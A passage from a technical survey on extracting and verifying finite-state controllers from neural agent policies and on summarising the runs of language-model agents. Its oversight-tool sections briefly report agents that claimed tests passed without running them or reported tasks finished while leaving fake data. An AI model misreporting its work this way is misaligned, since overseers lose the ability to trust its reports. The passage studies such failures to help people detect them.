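| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored the network in Asterix and Space Invaders, but lost about 90% or more of its score in both games when the actions became sticky. The network, which chooses its actions from the screen, did about as well as before.

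The pruned Atari machines would probably fail in the same way. A more informative test would compare each machine with its original network under sticky actions, which Danesh and colleagues do not report doing. If the original kept more of its score, its responses to the screen would be useful in situations that the deterministic game never produces. If both failed equally, that would support their view that the responses had no strategic value.

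### Random games

Danesh and colleagues tried their method on Atari games with randomness, but their preliminary experiments did not produce machines that were easy to analyse. The sequences of states from different episodes overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only one episode. A diagram of these runs is a set of long, mostly separate paths, with few decision points where we could compare them.

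The smallest machine may be hard to interpret for two reasons. The quantisation or the reductions may need improvement. Or the machine may be accurate, and the network may work by storing many fixed patterns of action from training. Given a new observation, such a network would follow the closest stored pattern.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose own controllers allow for randomness, gives some independent support for the first explanation. It attributes an exponential growth in memory states to this kind of quantisation, which rounds each unit separately. Two hidden states that differ slightly in one unit can then get different codes even if the agent would behave identically from both. Van Rossem and Saxe's network kept redundant states even in a task that needed only two, so having many states is not good evidence that a network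 has stored many patterns.

We could test this by finding similar moments in two episodes, copying the hidden state from one into the other, and letting the agent continue. If it usually kept playing as before, the separate codes would probably be redundant, and a better extraction method could merge them. If it instead began repeating actions from the other episode, that would suggest stored patterns. A better extraction method would not simplify such a policy. Danesh and colleagues suggest training recurrent policies differently to address this.

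## Extracting stochastic controllers that can be verified

A finite-state machine with 200 decision points is hard to read, but a program can still check it. If we have a complete model of the task, we can combine the machine with the model and calculate the agent's expected return exactly. With a recurrent network, we can usually only estimate the return by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

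The machines in the last two sections were deterministic. A finite-state controller also allows chance. It consists of:

- a finite set of memory nodes, one of which is the starting node
- an action function α(a | n, o), the probability of each action a in node n after observation o
- an update function η(n′ | n, o), the probability of each next node n′.

The action depends on both the node and the observation, as in a Mealy machine, so a controller often needs fewer nodes than a Moore machine would.

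### A forgetful agent, calculated exactly

Suppose the corridor agent has a 1% chance of forgetting the cue in each blank cell. Three nodes describe it, with Empty as the starting node:

| Node | Left cue | Right cue | Blank cell | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Forward, go to Left | Forward, go to Right | Forward, stay | Turn at random |
| Left | – | – | Forward, 99% stay, 1% go to Empty | Turn left |
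| Right | – | – | Forward, 99% stay, 1% go to Empty | Turn right |

To evaluate the controller, we pair every state s of the environment with every node n. The controller fixes the probability of each action, so the pairs form a Markov chain. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, o) Σₐ α(a | n, o) T(s′ | s, a)

where o is what the agent observes in s, and T is the environment's transition rule. The corridor has 102 states, which makes 306 pairs, though only 200 of them can occur. Each pair's value is the expected reward for the present step plus the average value of the next pair:

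V(s, n) = Σₐ α(a | n, o) R(s, a) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′)

This gives one equation per pair, and a program can solve them together. In the corridor, we can work backwards from the junction. There, after a left cue, Left has value 0.99 and Empty has value −0.01. One cell earlier, Left has value −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × (−0.01) = 0.97. At the start, the expected return is 0.99⁴⁹ − 0.51, or about 0.10. The agent still remembers the cue at the junction in 61% of runs and turns correctly in 81%.

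An average over 512 simulated runs would usually be within 0.07 of that figure, but an error of 0.07 would be large for a return of 0.10. Simulation is even less useful for rare failures. If the chance of forgetting were one in a million per cell, the agent would turn the wrong way about once in 41,000 runs. A test of 512 runs would almost certainly contain no such failure, but the calculation would account for it.

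The same chain can be used to calculate other properties, such as how likely a robot is to reach its target without hitting anything. Programs called model checkers do this for chains with billions of states. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) note that no algorithm can find the best policy for every partially observable task with no time limit, whereas checking a given finite controller is comparatively easy. They therefore use a neural network to generate the policy and a model checker to evaluate it.

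In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) stress that such guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. If the real corridor had 60 cells instead of 50, our forgetful controller would average −0.06.

### Extract, check and retrain

In their 2019 method, Carr and colleagues designed the controller's memory updates by hand, for example making it change node whenever an observation repeated. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) instead extracted the memory from the network, using a modified form of quantised bottleneck insertion. If the resulting controller failed its requirement, they used the model checker to identify the critical states and measured how random the controller's actions were there. Nearly random actions suggested that the network had not learned which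 action to take, so they trained it on new examples starting from those states. A clear preference for particular actions suggested that the controller needed more memory.

In the paper's example, an agent cannot tell three positions apart and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. Because this controller is deterministic, the method adds memory. The resulting two-node controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

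On the largest task, with 160,000 states, a nine-node controller reached its target without a collision with probability 0.98. A conventional planner ran out of memory on much smaller versions of the task. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but in one maze their controller's cost was 13.29, about 10% higher than the 12.04 found by another planner.

The networks learned from an expert that could see the full state. Such an expert never needs to look for information, so it is a poor teacher for tasks where the agent must gather it.

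### Lexpop

David Hudák and colleagues avoid this problem with Lexpop, the method they present in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, using only what the agent can observe. They have a complete model of the task but use it during training only as a simulator, running 256 copies at once.

Next they record about a million steps of the trained policy's observations and actions. The extraction uses only this record, not the network's hidden states, so it works for any kind of network. A model checker then combines the extracted controller with the model and computes the controller's value. The controller replaces the network, so the guarantee applies to the policy that will act.

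Lexpop can extract the controller in two ways. One is Alergia, a 1994 algorithm for learning probabilistic automata from examples. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended it to systems that respond to inputs, and tested it on slot machines. In Lexpop, the system is the agent, which responds to observations with actions.

Alergia first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges nodes if the agent's later behaviour does not differ detectably between them. In the corridor, the left-cue and right-cue branches contain the same actions for 50 steps, so the comparison has to extend to the junction to detect a difference.

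Alergia also needs enough data. Suppose we record the forgetful agent 100 times with each cue, and it turns left 81 times after a left cue and 19 times after a right one. The χ² test in Lexpop's version of Alergia would easily separate the two cases. With only four runs per cue, three of them correct, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.16). Alergia could then merge the branches, and the controller would turn at random.

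With unlimited data, Alergia finds the controller underlying the policy, if there is one. In practice, it performs poorly with many observations and actions, and users cannot easily set the size of the resulting controller.

### Choosing a memory node at random

The other extractor trains a surrogate network to choose the same actions as the policy. Its memory is limited to a number of nodes that the user sets in advance. Hudák and colleagues designed it to correct three faults in quantised bottlenecks.

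Rounding each unit separately makes the number of memory states grow exponentially with the number of units. The surrogate instead computes one score per node and picks a single node, so adding a node adds only one memory state.

Rounding also makes the next memory state deterministic, so a quantised bottleneck could not represent our agent's 1% chance of forgetting. The surrogate's scores instead define a probability for each node.

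The remaining fault is that the straight-through estimator biases the gradients during training. A random choice between nodes is hard to train for the same reason as rounding, so the surrogate uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax:

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

Here p contains the scores, g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. Picking the node with the largest p + g would select each node with exactly the probability given by the scores. The softmax replaces this choice with a blend of the nodes that changes smoothly with the scores. If two nodes' totals differ by 1, the blend is 73% to 27% at τ = 1, but 99.995% to 0.005% at τ = 0.1. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it, so the blend comes close to a choice of one node.

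Afterwards, the program feeds the surrogate every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities of each action and each next node in tables, which form the controller.

### What the controllers achieved

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a planner that builds controllers directly from the model. SAYNT had 30 minutes per task. Lexpop took about 23 minutes to train the network and another two to eight to extract a controller. Higher values are better, and the surrogate's controllers all had three nodes:

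| Task | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia (nodes) | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
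| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The surrogate's controllers came within about 5% of the network's value on every task, and Alergia's came within about 10%. In the maze, the network beat the planner, but this small loss meant that the extracted controllers did not. Lexpop clearly failed on Rocks because the network was already far behind SAYNT, not because of the extraction.

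Lexpop's advantage over SAYNT is on the larger tasks, where SAYNT relied mainly on an initial policy without memory and could not improve it in the time available.

The gap between network and controller is approximate because the network's values come from simulation, with unfinished runs counted as failures. Hudák and colleagues also removed illegal actions from the policy before recording it for extraction, whereas the simulator had replaced them with random actions during training. Some of the gap may therefore come from these choices rather than from the conversion.

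### Preparing for the worst model

Exact evaluation is especially useful when we do not know which model is right. Suppose the corridor could be anywhere from 10 to 60 cells long. The forgetful controller does worst with 60 cells, so a team that wants a reliable agent would train on that length.

The robust version of Lexpop automates this for families of up to 12,000 models. It extracts a controller, finds the model in which that controller performs worst, adds that model to the training set, and trains the network further. Choosing models at random instead made training unstable on a drone task and gave the controller much poorer worst-case performance.

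Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with the algorithm from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), which improves a controller using calculations over the whole model. That algorithm did better on the two smallest tasks. On the drone task, however, its worst-case chance of success was 0.01, against 0.59 for Lexpop. Its calculations needed so much computing on that task that the researchers had to limit it to one memory node.

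Extraction was also harder in this setting. On a large obstacle-avoidance task, the gap between the extracted controller and the network grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the surrogate keep a continuous memory, it matched the network again, so the loss came from limiting the memory to ten nodes.

### A state machine inside a robot

All of this requires a complete model with a finite number of observations, which a robot with a camera does not have. Pan and colleagues still learn a finite-state machine from recordings of robots. They cluster the observations into symbols, then train a recurrent network to summarise the robot's history. From this they build a probabilistic Mealy machine whose nodes correspond to phases of the task, such as grasping or aligning. The machine supplies the average action for the current phase, and a second neural network adds a correction.

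With 23 million parameters, this system inserted a peg in 63% of attempts, compared with 53% for the best competing method tested. On a real robot, it stacked Lego bricks in 88% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5, a general-purpose robot model with 3.4 billion parameters. The Lego rates match 15 and 10 successes in 17 attempts, so the real-world evidence is limited.

The state machine is easy to read. GPT named its nodes from representative images, and a loop at the "Align" node shows that the robot tries again when a brick does not fit. But the correction network decides the exact movement and, at a branch, influences which phase comes next, so proving a property of the state machine would not prove that the robot has it.

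### When a proof carries over to the network

Lexpop discards the network and keeps the extracted controller. Keeping the network instead requires showing that it will always behave like the extracted controller. Papazov and colleagues used two extraction methods to work out conditions for this with their arithmetic controllers.

The first method links any two recorded hidden states that are less than a distance ε apart, and each connected group becomes a state of the machine. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, the method merges those others. If a merge would combine groups with different actions, the method halves ε and starts again.

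A proof about this machine also holds for the network if no further run of the network would change the graph. Testing can provide evidence for this condition but cannot prove it. In the extraction for decimal multiplication, the graph last changed on run 1,870 of 2,000.

The second method, annealing, applies to a version of the network whose weights are probabilities. Papazov and colleagues continue training with a penalty of 1 − Σp² on each set of probabilities. The penalty is zero only when one probability in the set is 1. They increase it 10-billion-fold over 5,000 updates, then take the most likely next state and action in each case. The extra training changes the weights, so any guarantee applies to the annealed network.

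The hidden state of the annealed network should contain a 1 for the machine's current state and 0 elsewhere, but small errors remain. Let ε now be the largest total error, μ the smallest lead that the machine's chosen action has over any other, and ρ the largest rounding error in an action's score. The network always acts like the machine if

μ > ε + 2ρ

This has to hold for every valid input and at every step. Suppose a corridor agent's lead is 0.5 and its error grows by 0.001 per cell. The agent is safe in a 50-cell corridor, but it may turn the wrong way in a 1,000-cell corridor.

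The proofs about the machines themselves do not depend on these conditions. GPT-6 Astra wrote eight of the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. The machines are equivalent to the expert programs but not identical. For binary addition, the expert program had 11 states, while grouping produced a machine with 22 and annealing one with 17. Papazov and colleagues also proved that for agents with unlimited external memory, no general procedure can determine how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that two agents always agree.

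Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check the network directly instead. For a given situation, they take the hidden states the agent could plausibly be in and estimate what share would lead to an unwanted action. In the corridor, after a left cue, this could be the share of plausible hidden states at the junction that produce a right turn. Computing the share exactly is intractable in general, so they sample and give an error bound that holds with high confidence. They use a trained classifier to identify the plausible hidden states, so the estimate also depends on the classifier's accuracy.

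Marzari and Marchesini object that extracting finite-state machines, as Carr and colleagues did, scales exponentially with the size of the hidden state. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Lexpop's surrogate, because the user chooses its number of nodes. But evaluating Lexpop's controller requires a model of the task, whereas Marzari and Marchesini's method needs only a simulator.

### Verified but unreadable

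Lexpop's controllers can be hard to understand even with only three memory nodes, because the action also depends on the observation. The maze has 22 observations, so a three-node controller has at most 66 rows, which a person could read. Evade has about 158,000 observations, so its three-node controller may have about 474,000 rows, each with probabilities for up to seven actions. A model checker can calculate that this controller succeeds 84% of the time, but nobody could learn its strategy by reading the table. The nodes are also unnamed, as they are in the machines that Koul and colleagues extracted.

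A model checker also evaluates only the properties we specify. In the corridor, an agent that always turns left and one that turns at random have the same expected return, −0.51. The model checker could compute how often each agent turns left (100% and 50%), but we would first have to suspect that an agent favours one side. A reader of the five-state diagram could see that at a glance.

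## Summarising the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and instructions and runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record of the run so far and writes its next action, often with reasoning or a message to the user. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

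Many of the methods in the earlier sections need information that language-model agents do not provide. A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of text, not a Q-value for each action, so HIGHLIGHTS cannot compute its importance scores. The agent's observations are pages of text, and two runs of the same task rarely contain identical pages, so a policy graph with a node for every page would be little more than a list of separate runs.

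Language-model agents are easier to follow in one respect, because the record of a run is also most of the agent's memory. If such an agent walked down the corridor, a reader could find the cue in the text that the model reads at the junction, but could not tell from the record whether the model had used it.

The main difficulty is the length and number of the runs. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) note that a run often has between 10 and more than 100 turns and contains 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (word fragments). Tasks in the *Gym-Anything* benchmark (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) often take over 500 steps. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 252,557 sessions from two harnesses in six weeks. Reading one session every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would take more than 14 years.

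### Summarise, cluster or label

One approach is to have a language model summarise each run, then group the summaries. Clio, a 2024 system for studying how people use AI, and Docent, a 2025 tool for examining agents' runs, both use a model to read the records. Dar (2026) objects in *Taxi* that this costs too much for a company with millions of recorded steps, so in practice the model reads only a sample.

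Min and colleagues used this approach to find undesirable behaviours. A cheap model read 20,000 sessions and noted anything that looked wrong, with evidence. A stronger model grouped equivalent findings, and the researchers selected groups that recurred and that a program could locate in a log. They identified 28 kinds of behaviour, such as repeating a failed action unchanged or claiming that tests had passed without running them.

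For the other 232,557 sessions, programs searched for signs of a chosen behaviour, and the cheap model checked only the matches. With the same token budget, this method found more confirmed cases than having the model read sessions directly. Two people checked each of 100 cases, and both confirmed the behaviour in 84. But the method cannot find a behaviour that leaves no recognisable sign, such as a mistaken assumption that the agent never writes down.

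A summary can also repeat an agent's false account of its own work. Aggarwal and colleagues had Claude agents install and configure software, and found that the agents sometimes reported finishing when they had left a program at its setup screen or filled it with fake data. Screenshots showed these failures, so the researchers had a second agent check the reports against them. A summariser that reads only the agent's messages cannot make this check. We saw a related problem with text summaries of game-playing agents, which attributed poor strategy to an agent that moved at random.

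Another approach is to cluster the steps. Dar's system, Taxi, converts each step into a vector representing its meaning, groups the vectors with K-means, and has a language model name each cluster from a few examples. This takes little enough computation to cover every step. A new step joins the nearest cluster, and each run becomes a path through a limited number of states.

However, steps with similar wording can involve different behaviour. Fixing a failing test and deleting it might produce similar vectors, because both steps edit the same file. Dar also acknowledges that long blocks of code can obscure what matters in a step, and that old clusters may fit new behaviour badly. Users can correct for this by adding clusters based on text patterns or written definitions. Dar, whose company built Taxi, says even the simplest clusters tend to be useful for debugging.

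In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions are useful by acting on them. They had a model break down an agent's outputs into features such as conditions and reasons, then used a decision tree to find the features that separated successful runs from failures. Turning these features into extra instructions for the agent raised its accuracy on a set of research tasks by 5.2 percentage points. Comparing successes with failures cannot reveal mistakes that occur in every run, so they added a separate check for them.

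The remaining approach labels each step using a fixed set of categories, which makes agents easier to compare. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, used code to sort 184 command patterns into six categories, such as exploration. The agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the code identifies only the type of command, so it counts a search as exploration whatever the agent's reason for searching.

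A model can label steps by their purpose, but less reliably. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model assign steps to groups such as planning, reasoning and reflection. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, the kappa between the model's labels and the person's was only 0.30.

People can correct such labels, but it takes a lot of time. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted labels for 1,794 coding runs, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. The kappa between them was 0.78 to 0.94, although working from the same draft may have made them agree more. They found that in half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Half were unrecoverable by about step 12, and half showed an outward sign of the error by about step 16. A summary that concentrates on the end of a failed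 run may therefore describe the effects of the decisive error without mentioning the error itself.

| Approach | Coverage | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model summarises runs | Usually a sample | Model reads whole runs | False claims by the agent, rare behaviour |
| Code finds candidates and a model checks them | All runs, for chosen behaviours | Writing the search, checking matches | Behaviour with no recognisable sign |
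| Steps are clustered by meaning | All steps | One vector per step | Differences that the wording hides |
| Code assigns fixed labels | Nearly all steps | Writing the rules | The purpose of an action |
| A model assigns fixed labels | Usually a sample | One or more model calls per step | Anything outside the categories |
| People correct a model's labels | A small sample | Human time | Rare behaviour |

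### Traits that persist across tasks

Zhao, Gao and colleagues used labelled steps to ask whether language models have consistent habits as agents across tasks and harnesses. For their method, A-B-D ("agent behavioural data"), they started with 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks. They removed unsuitable runs, then took at most 30 from each combination of model, task type and harness, balancing successes and failures where possible. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses.

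The limit of 30 keeps the analysis affordable, but such a small sample would usually miss a danger that occurs in 1% of runs.

They described each run with 318 features. Of these, 211 measured patterns in the labelled actions, such as how often planning follows reflection or how much reasoning happens early in the run. The other 107 measured the agent's choice of words, such as its share of pronouns or negations.

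The next step was to remove the effects of the task and the harness. For each feature, they fitted

y = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + e

where y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a baseline, the next three terms are the contributions of the task, harness and model, and e is what remains. They then subtracted the task and harness contributions.

Suppose harness A tells agents to write plans and harness B does not, and these are the shares of steps that contain planning:

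| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 40% |
| Model Y | 50% | 30% |

Harness A adds 20 percentage points over harness B for both models, and X scores 10 points higher than Y in either harness. If the logs contained only X in A and Y in B, the difference between the models would appear to be 30 points, and we could not tell how much of it came from the harness. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded harnesses that had run only one model.

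The correction assumes that a harness has the same effect on every model. If A's instruction increased planning in X but not in Y, subtracting one number for the harness would be wrong for both.

They then kept the features that passed three tests:

- A model's average for a task had to be similar in two random halves of its runs, which 179 features passed.
- Models that scored high on one task had to tend to score high on others. This left 118.
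- At least 10% of the remaining variation had to be between models instead of between runs of the same model. This left 79.

The last requirement is modest, since even for the feature that best distinguished models, the use of "we", about half the variation was between runs of the same model. These traits describe averages over many runs and may not reliably predict what an agent will do in its next run.

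Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, reduced the 79 features to six factors. Zhao and colleagues named the two that concern actions "planful" and "deliberate", and the four that concern language "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist". Some of these names are easy to misread, since "talkative" measures the use of full sentences, not the amount of text, and "responsible" measures the use of words like "we" and "please".

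Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 the least. More planful models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38), but newer models were also more planful (0.42), so planning may not explain the higher success rate. The factors were almost unrelated to the models' descriptions of their own personalities in questionnaires (an average absolute correlation of 0.11).

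To check that the factors did not depend on one kind of task, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. The two action factors hardly changed. The absolutist factor changed a lot when software engineering tasks were left out and disappeared when dialogue tasks were. The researchers did not repeat the analysis leaving out each harness, which would have tested more directly whether the traits belong to the models.

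The labels are a bigger weakness. Agreement with the human annotator was only 0.22 for planning, and slightly worse than chance for evaluation and reflection. Yet the features that contribute most to "planful" are how often planning follows evaluation and reflection. These figures are rough, because the comparison covered only eight runs and one annotator. Still, a labelling model that always gives certain phrases the same label could produce stable differences between agents without measuring planning. It may be safer to read "planful" as "often announces its next step".

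### When longer runs look worse

Run length is easy to measure, and many clusterings will reflect it. Ma and colleagues studied 64,380 attempts to fix software problems by 126 combinations of a model and a harness. In at least 88% of the combinations for which they could measure the effect, shorter runs were more successful. A developer who saw a cluster of long, mostly failed runs might therefore limit the number of steps.

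But harder tasks tend to take longer and to fail more often. Difficulty alone could make long runs look bad, even if the extra steps helped on every task. Here is an invented example with 200 runs:

| | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All tasks | 76 of 100 (76%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

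Long runs do better than short ones on both easy and hard tasks, but worse overall because most of them are attempts at hard tasks. A step limit would make performance worse here. Clustering the runs only by length, into short and long, would show only the overall results in the bottom row.

Pooling different harnesses can mislead in a similar way. Ma and colleagues found that 47 combinations succeeded more often when their error rate was lower, and 48 when it was higher. They suggest that a long series of actions after an error may mean that the agent is lost if the harness is built for open-ended exploration, or that it is steadily repairing the program if the harness is built around editing and testing. The harness also accounted for 64% of the variation in how strongly run length was related to success, and the model for 10%.

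### Predicting outcomes from paths

Comparing runs of the same task controls for differences in difficulty between tasks. Gill and colleagues did this with three models on three benchmarks, running each model 50 times per task. They used only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

They converted every action and environment response into a vector of 3,072 numbers. In one version, they clustered these vectors separately for each task, so that each run became a path through numbered states. Their diagram of 100 runs of one customer-service task shows the states at each step, each coloured by the success rate of the runs that passed through it. A reader can follow the runs from left to right and see where the successful and failed ones separate.

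To test how much the paths reveal, they trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs of a task and predicted the outcomes of the rest. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one successful and one failed run at random, the AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the ranges across the three models:

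| Method | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered states, ignoring order | 0.86–0.92 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Clustered states, sequences of up to five | 0.85–0.89 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Average of all vectors, without clusters | 0.89–0.93 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Precog-RM | 0.93–0.95 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.78–0.87 |

Clustered states predict outcomes well, but using their order seldom improves the predictions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, classifiers that used longer sequences did worse than those that ignored order. They had only 33 training runs, which may have been too few to learn from sequences. These results mostly show that successful and failed runs contain different kinds of step, and give less information about how runs move from one step to the next.

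The last row shows Gill and colleagues' main method, which doesn't use clusters. They trained a small neural network on many tasks to convert runs into vectors, so that successful and failed runs of the same task are separated. For a new task, the program separately averages the vectors of a few known successes and a few known failures, then checks which average a new run's vector is closer to. With two examples of each outcome, it did as well as the best simple classifier did with eight.

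It also works on unfinished runs. Using it to stop runs early during training cut computation by up to 47.3%, with little change in the trained agent's performance. It doesn't explain failures, though, because the dimensions of its vectors have no names and its predictions don't identify the step that went wrong.

### A finite-state machine from the log

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a diagram whose states do have names. Their method needs only the log:

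1. Convert each message into an activity, such as "search" or "edit". The rules usually take the name of the tool that the agent called, or the sender and type of the message.
2. Arrange the runs in a prefix tree, as Alergia does.
3. Merge all the nodes that the same activity leads to.
4. Remove any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

In their example, a run consists of the activities user, search, edit, search and execute. The prefix tree is a line of six nodes, counting the starting one, and "search" leads to two of them. Step 3 merges those two, which leaves five states. If the log contains enough similar runs for every transition to survive step 4, the machine is:

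| State | Possible next activities |
|---|---|
| Start | User |
| User | Search |
| Search | Edit, execute |
| Edit | Search |
| Execute | – |

The line now contains a loop, because the agent can go from search to edit and back any number of times. The machine also allows runs that were not in the log, such as one that goes straight from search to execute.

Each state represents the latest activity, and the machine has no other memory. It is the simplest kind of policy graph, so, like the four-node graph, it would lose the link between the corridor's cue and the turn.

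The number of states is one more than the number of activities, so it depends on the rules in step 1. Cho and colleagues' machine for an airline's customer-service agent has 6 states if the rules distinguish only the sender and type of each message, and 18 if they also distinguish the tools. Their machines for twelve datasets have between 7 and 43 states. The small number of states makes the machines easy to read, but does not show that the agents have simple strategies. Alergia, which compares the behaviour that follows two nodes before merging them, produced up to six times as many states from the same logs.

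### Replay fitness

To measure how well a machine matches a run, Cho and colleagues replay the run's activities and count how many the machine can follow:

replay fitness = activities followed / activities in the run

If the machine can follow 18 of a run's 20 activities, that run's fitness is 0.9. A dataset's fitness is the average over its runs. On runs the researchers had kept out of the log, fitness was at least 0.997 for all twelve datasets.

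High fitness by itself means little, because a machine with one state that allows every activity has a fitness of 1. Cho and colleagues therefore also replayed false runs. In the datasets they tested, their machines could fully follow none of the random sequences and at most 0.1% of real runs with their activities shuffled. Smaller changes were harder to detect. In the phone-support dataset, the machine could still follow 39% of runs after the researchers deleted one activity.

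In the corridor, a run with a left cue and a right turn would also get a fitness of 1, because fitness measures only whether each activity may follow the one before it. For the coding agent SWE-agent, knowing the latest activity reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 to 1.06 bits, and knowing the latest two reduces it to 0.80 bits. The machine therefore loses some information about the agent's next activity, even with a fitness of 0.999.

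### Predicting failure from the machine

Replay fitness predicts failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Nearly every run fits almost perfectly, whether it succeeds or not.

Cho and colleagues did better by using the machine to organise other information. For each state, they recorded how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred. They also measured how surprising each activity was, as −log₂ p, where p is the estimated probability of that activity in the current state. An activity with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 adds 6. A classifier trained on these features gave the following results:

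| Dataset | Tasks | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Phone support | 43 | 0.94 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 25 | 0.90 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 15 | 0.89 |
| AgentNet | Desktop software | 25 | 0.89 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 18 | 0.86 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 25 | 0.80 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 19 | 0.78 |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 27 | 0.77 |
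| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic | 10 | 0.70 |

The machine contributes only part of this. In a separate comparison on the phone-support data, a neural network scored 0.962 with ordinary features, such as run length and how often each activity occurred, and 0.969 with features from the machine. For SWE-agent, the machine's features raised the AUROC of a simpler classifier from 0.793 to 0.813.

Some features also nearly reveal the outcome. The best sign of success for SWE-agent was ending the run by submitting its work. In a dataset of phone-app tasks, the final activity was "complete" or "incomplete", so the classifier scored a perfect 1, and the researchers excluded that result.

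A warning before a run ends would be more useful. Cho and colleagues wrote two simple rules that flag a SWE-agent run as likely to fail when it is about a third complete, mainly because it keeps repeating the same activities. Of the flagged runs, 85.9% failed, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so a developer would learn almost nothing from a flag. The machine's features ranked runs somewhat better at that stage, with an AUROC of 0.66.

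They also built separate machines from SWE-agent's successes and failures. The success machine had 9 states and the failure machine had 25, which they take as evidence of chaotic exploration. However, there were more than five times as many failures as successes, and the failed runs were longer, so rare activities had many more chances to appear in them. The amount of data could therefore explain much of the difference.

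### One machine for four models

The three τ²-bench datasets contain runs by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini on the same tasks. For each dataset, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' runs. Each machine replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000.

This is a weak test, because the log already included runs by every model. In a stricter test, they built a machine from one model's runs and replayed the other models' runs on it. The average fitness was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for phone support. The models therefore did nearly the same things in nearly the same order.

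Cho and colleagues conclude that the harness shapes the machine's structure more than the model does. If the structure came from the model, a different model should produce a different machine. A harness also limits what can happen next. In the airline dataset, for example, only a user reply can follow a text message from the agent.

But the four models shared their tasks as well as their tools and instructions, so we cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks. To isolate the harness's effect, we have to change the harness and keep the model and tasks the same. Ma and colleagues compared runs from three models that had each run in six to eight harnesses on the same collection of software problems. Changing the harness made a large difference to every feature of the agents' actions that they measured. They also compared 33 models in one harness and found that the model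 made a difference too.

A finite-state machine that fits four models equally well mainly describes what agents with these tools do on these tasks, and cannot explain what is particular to any one model. The models differ in how often they take each transition and in what they do within a state. For example, "Edit" is the same state whether the agent repairs a file or ruins it. If a developer replaces the model and the old machine still has a fitness of 1, the new model may nevertheless behave differently from the old one.

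Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one model's runs and tested them on new runs by the same model and by the other models. The average AUROC was 0.877 for the same model and 0.786 for the others, so some signs of failure are specific to a model.

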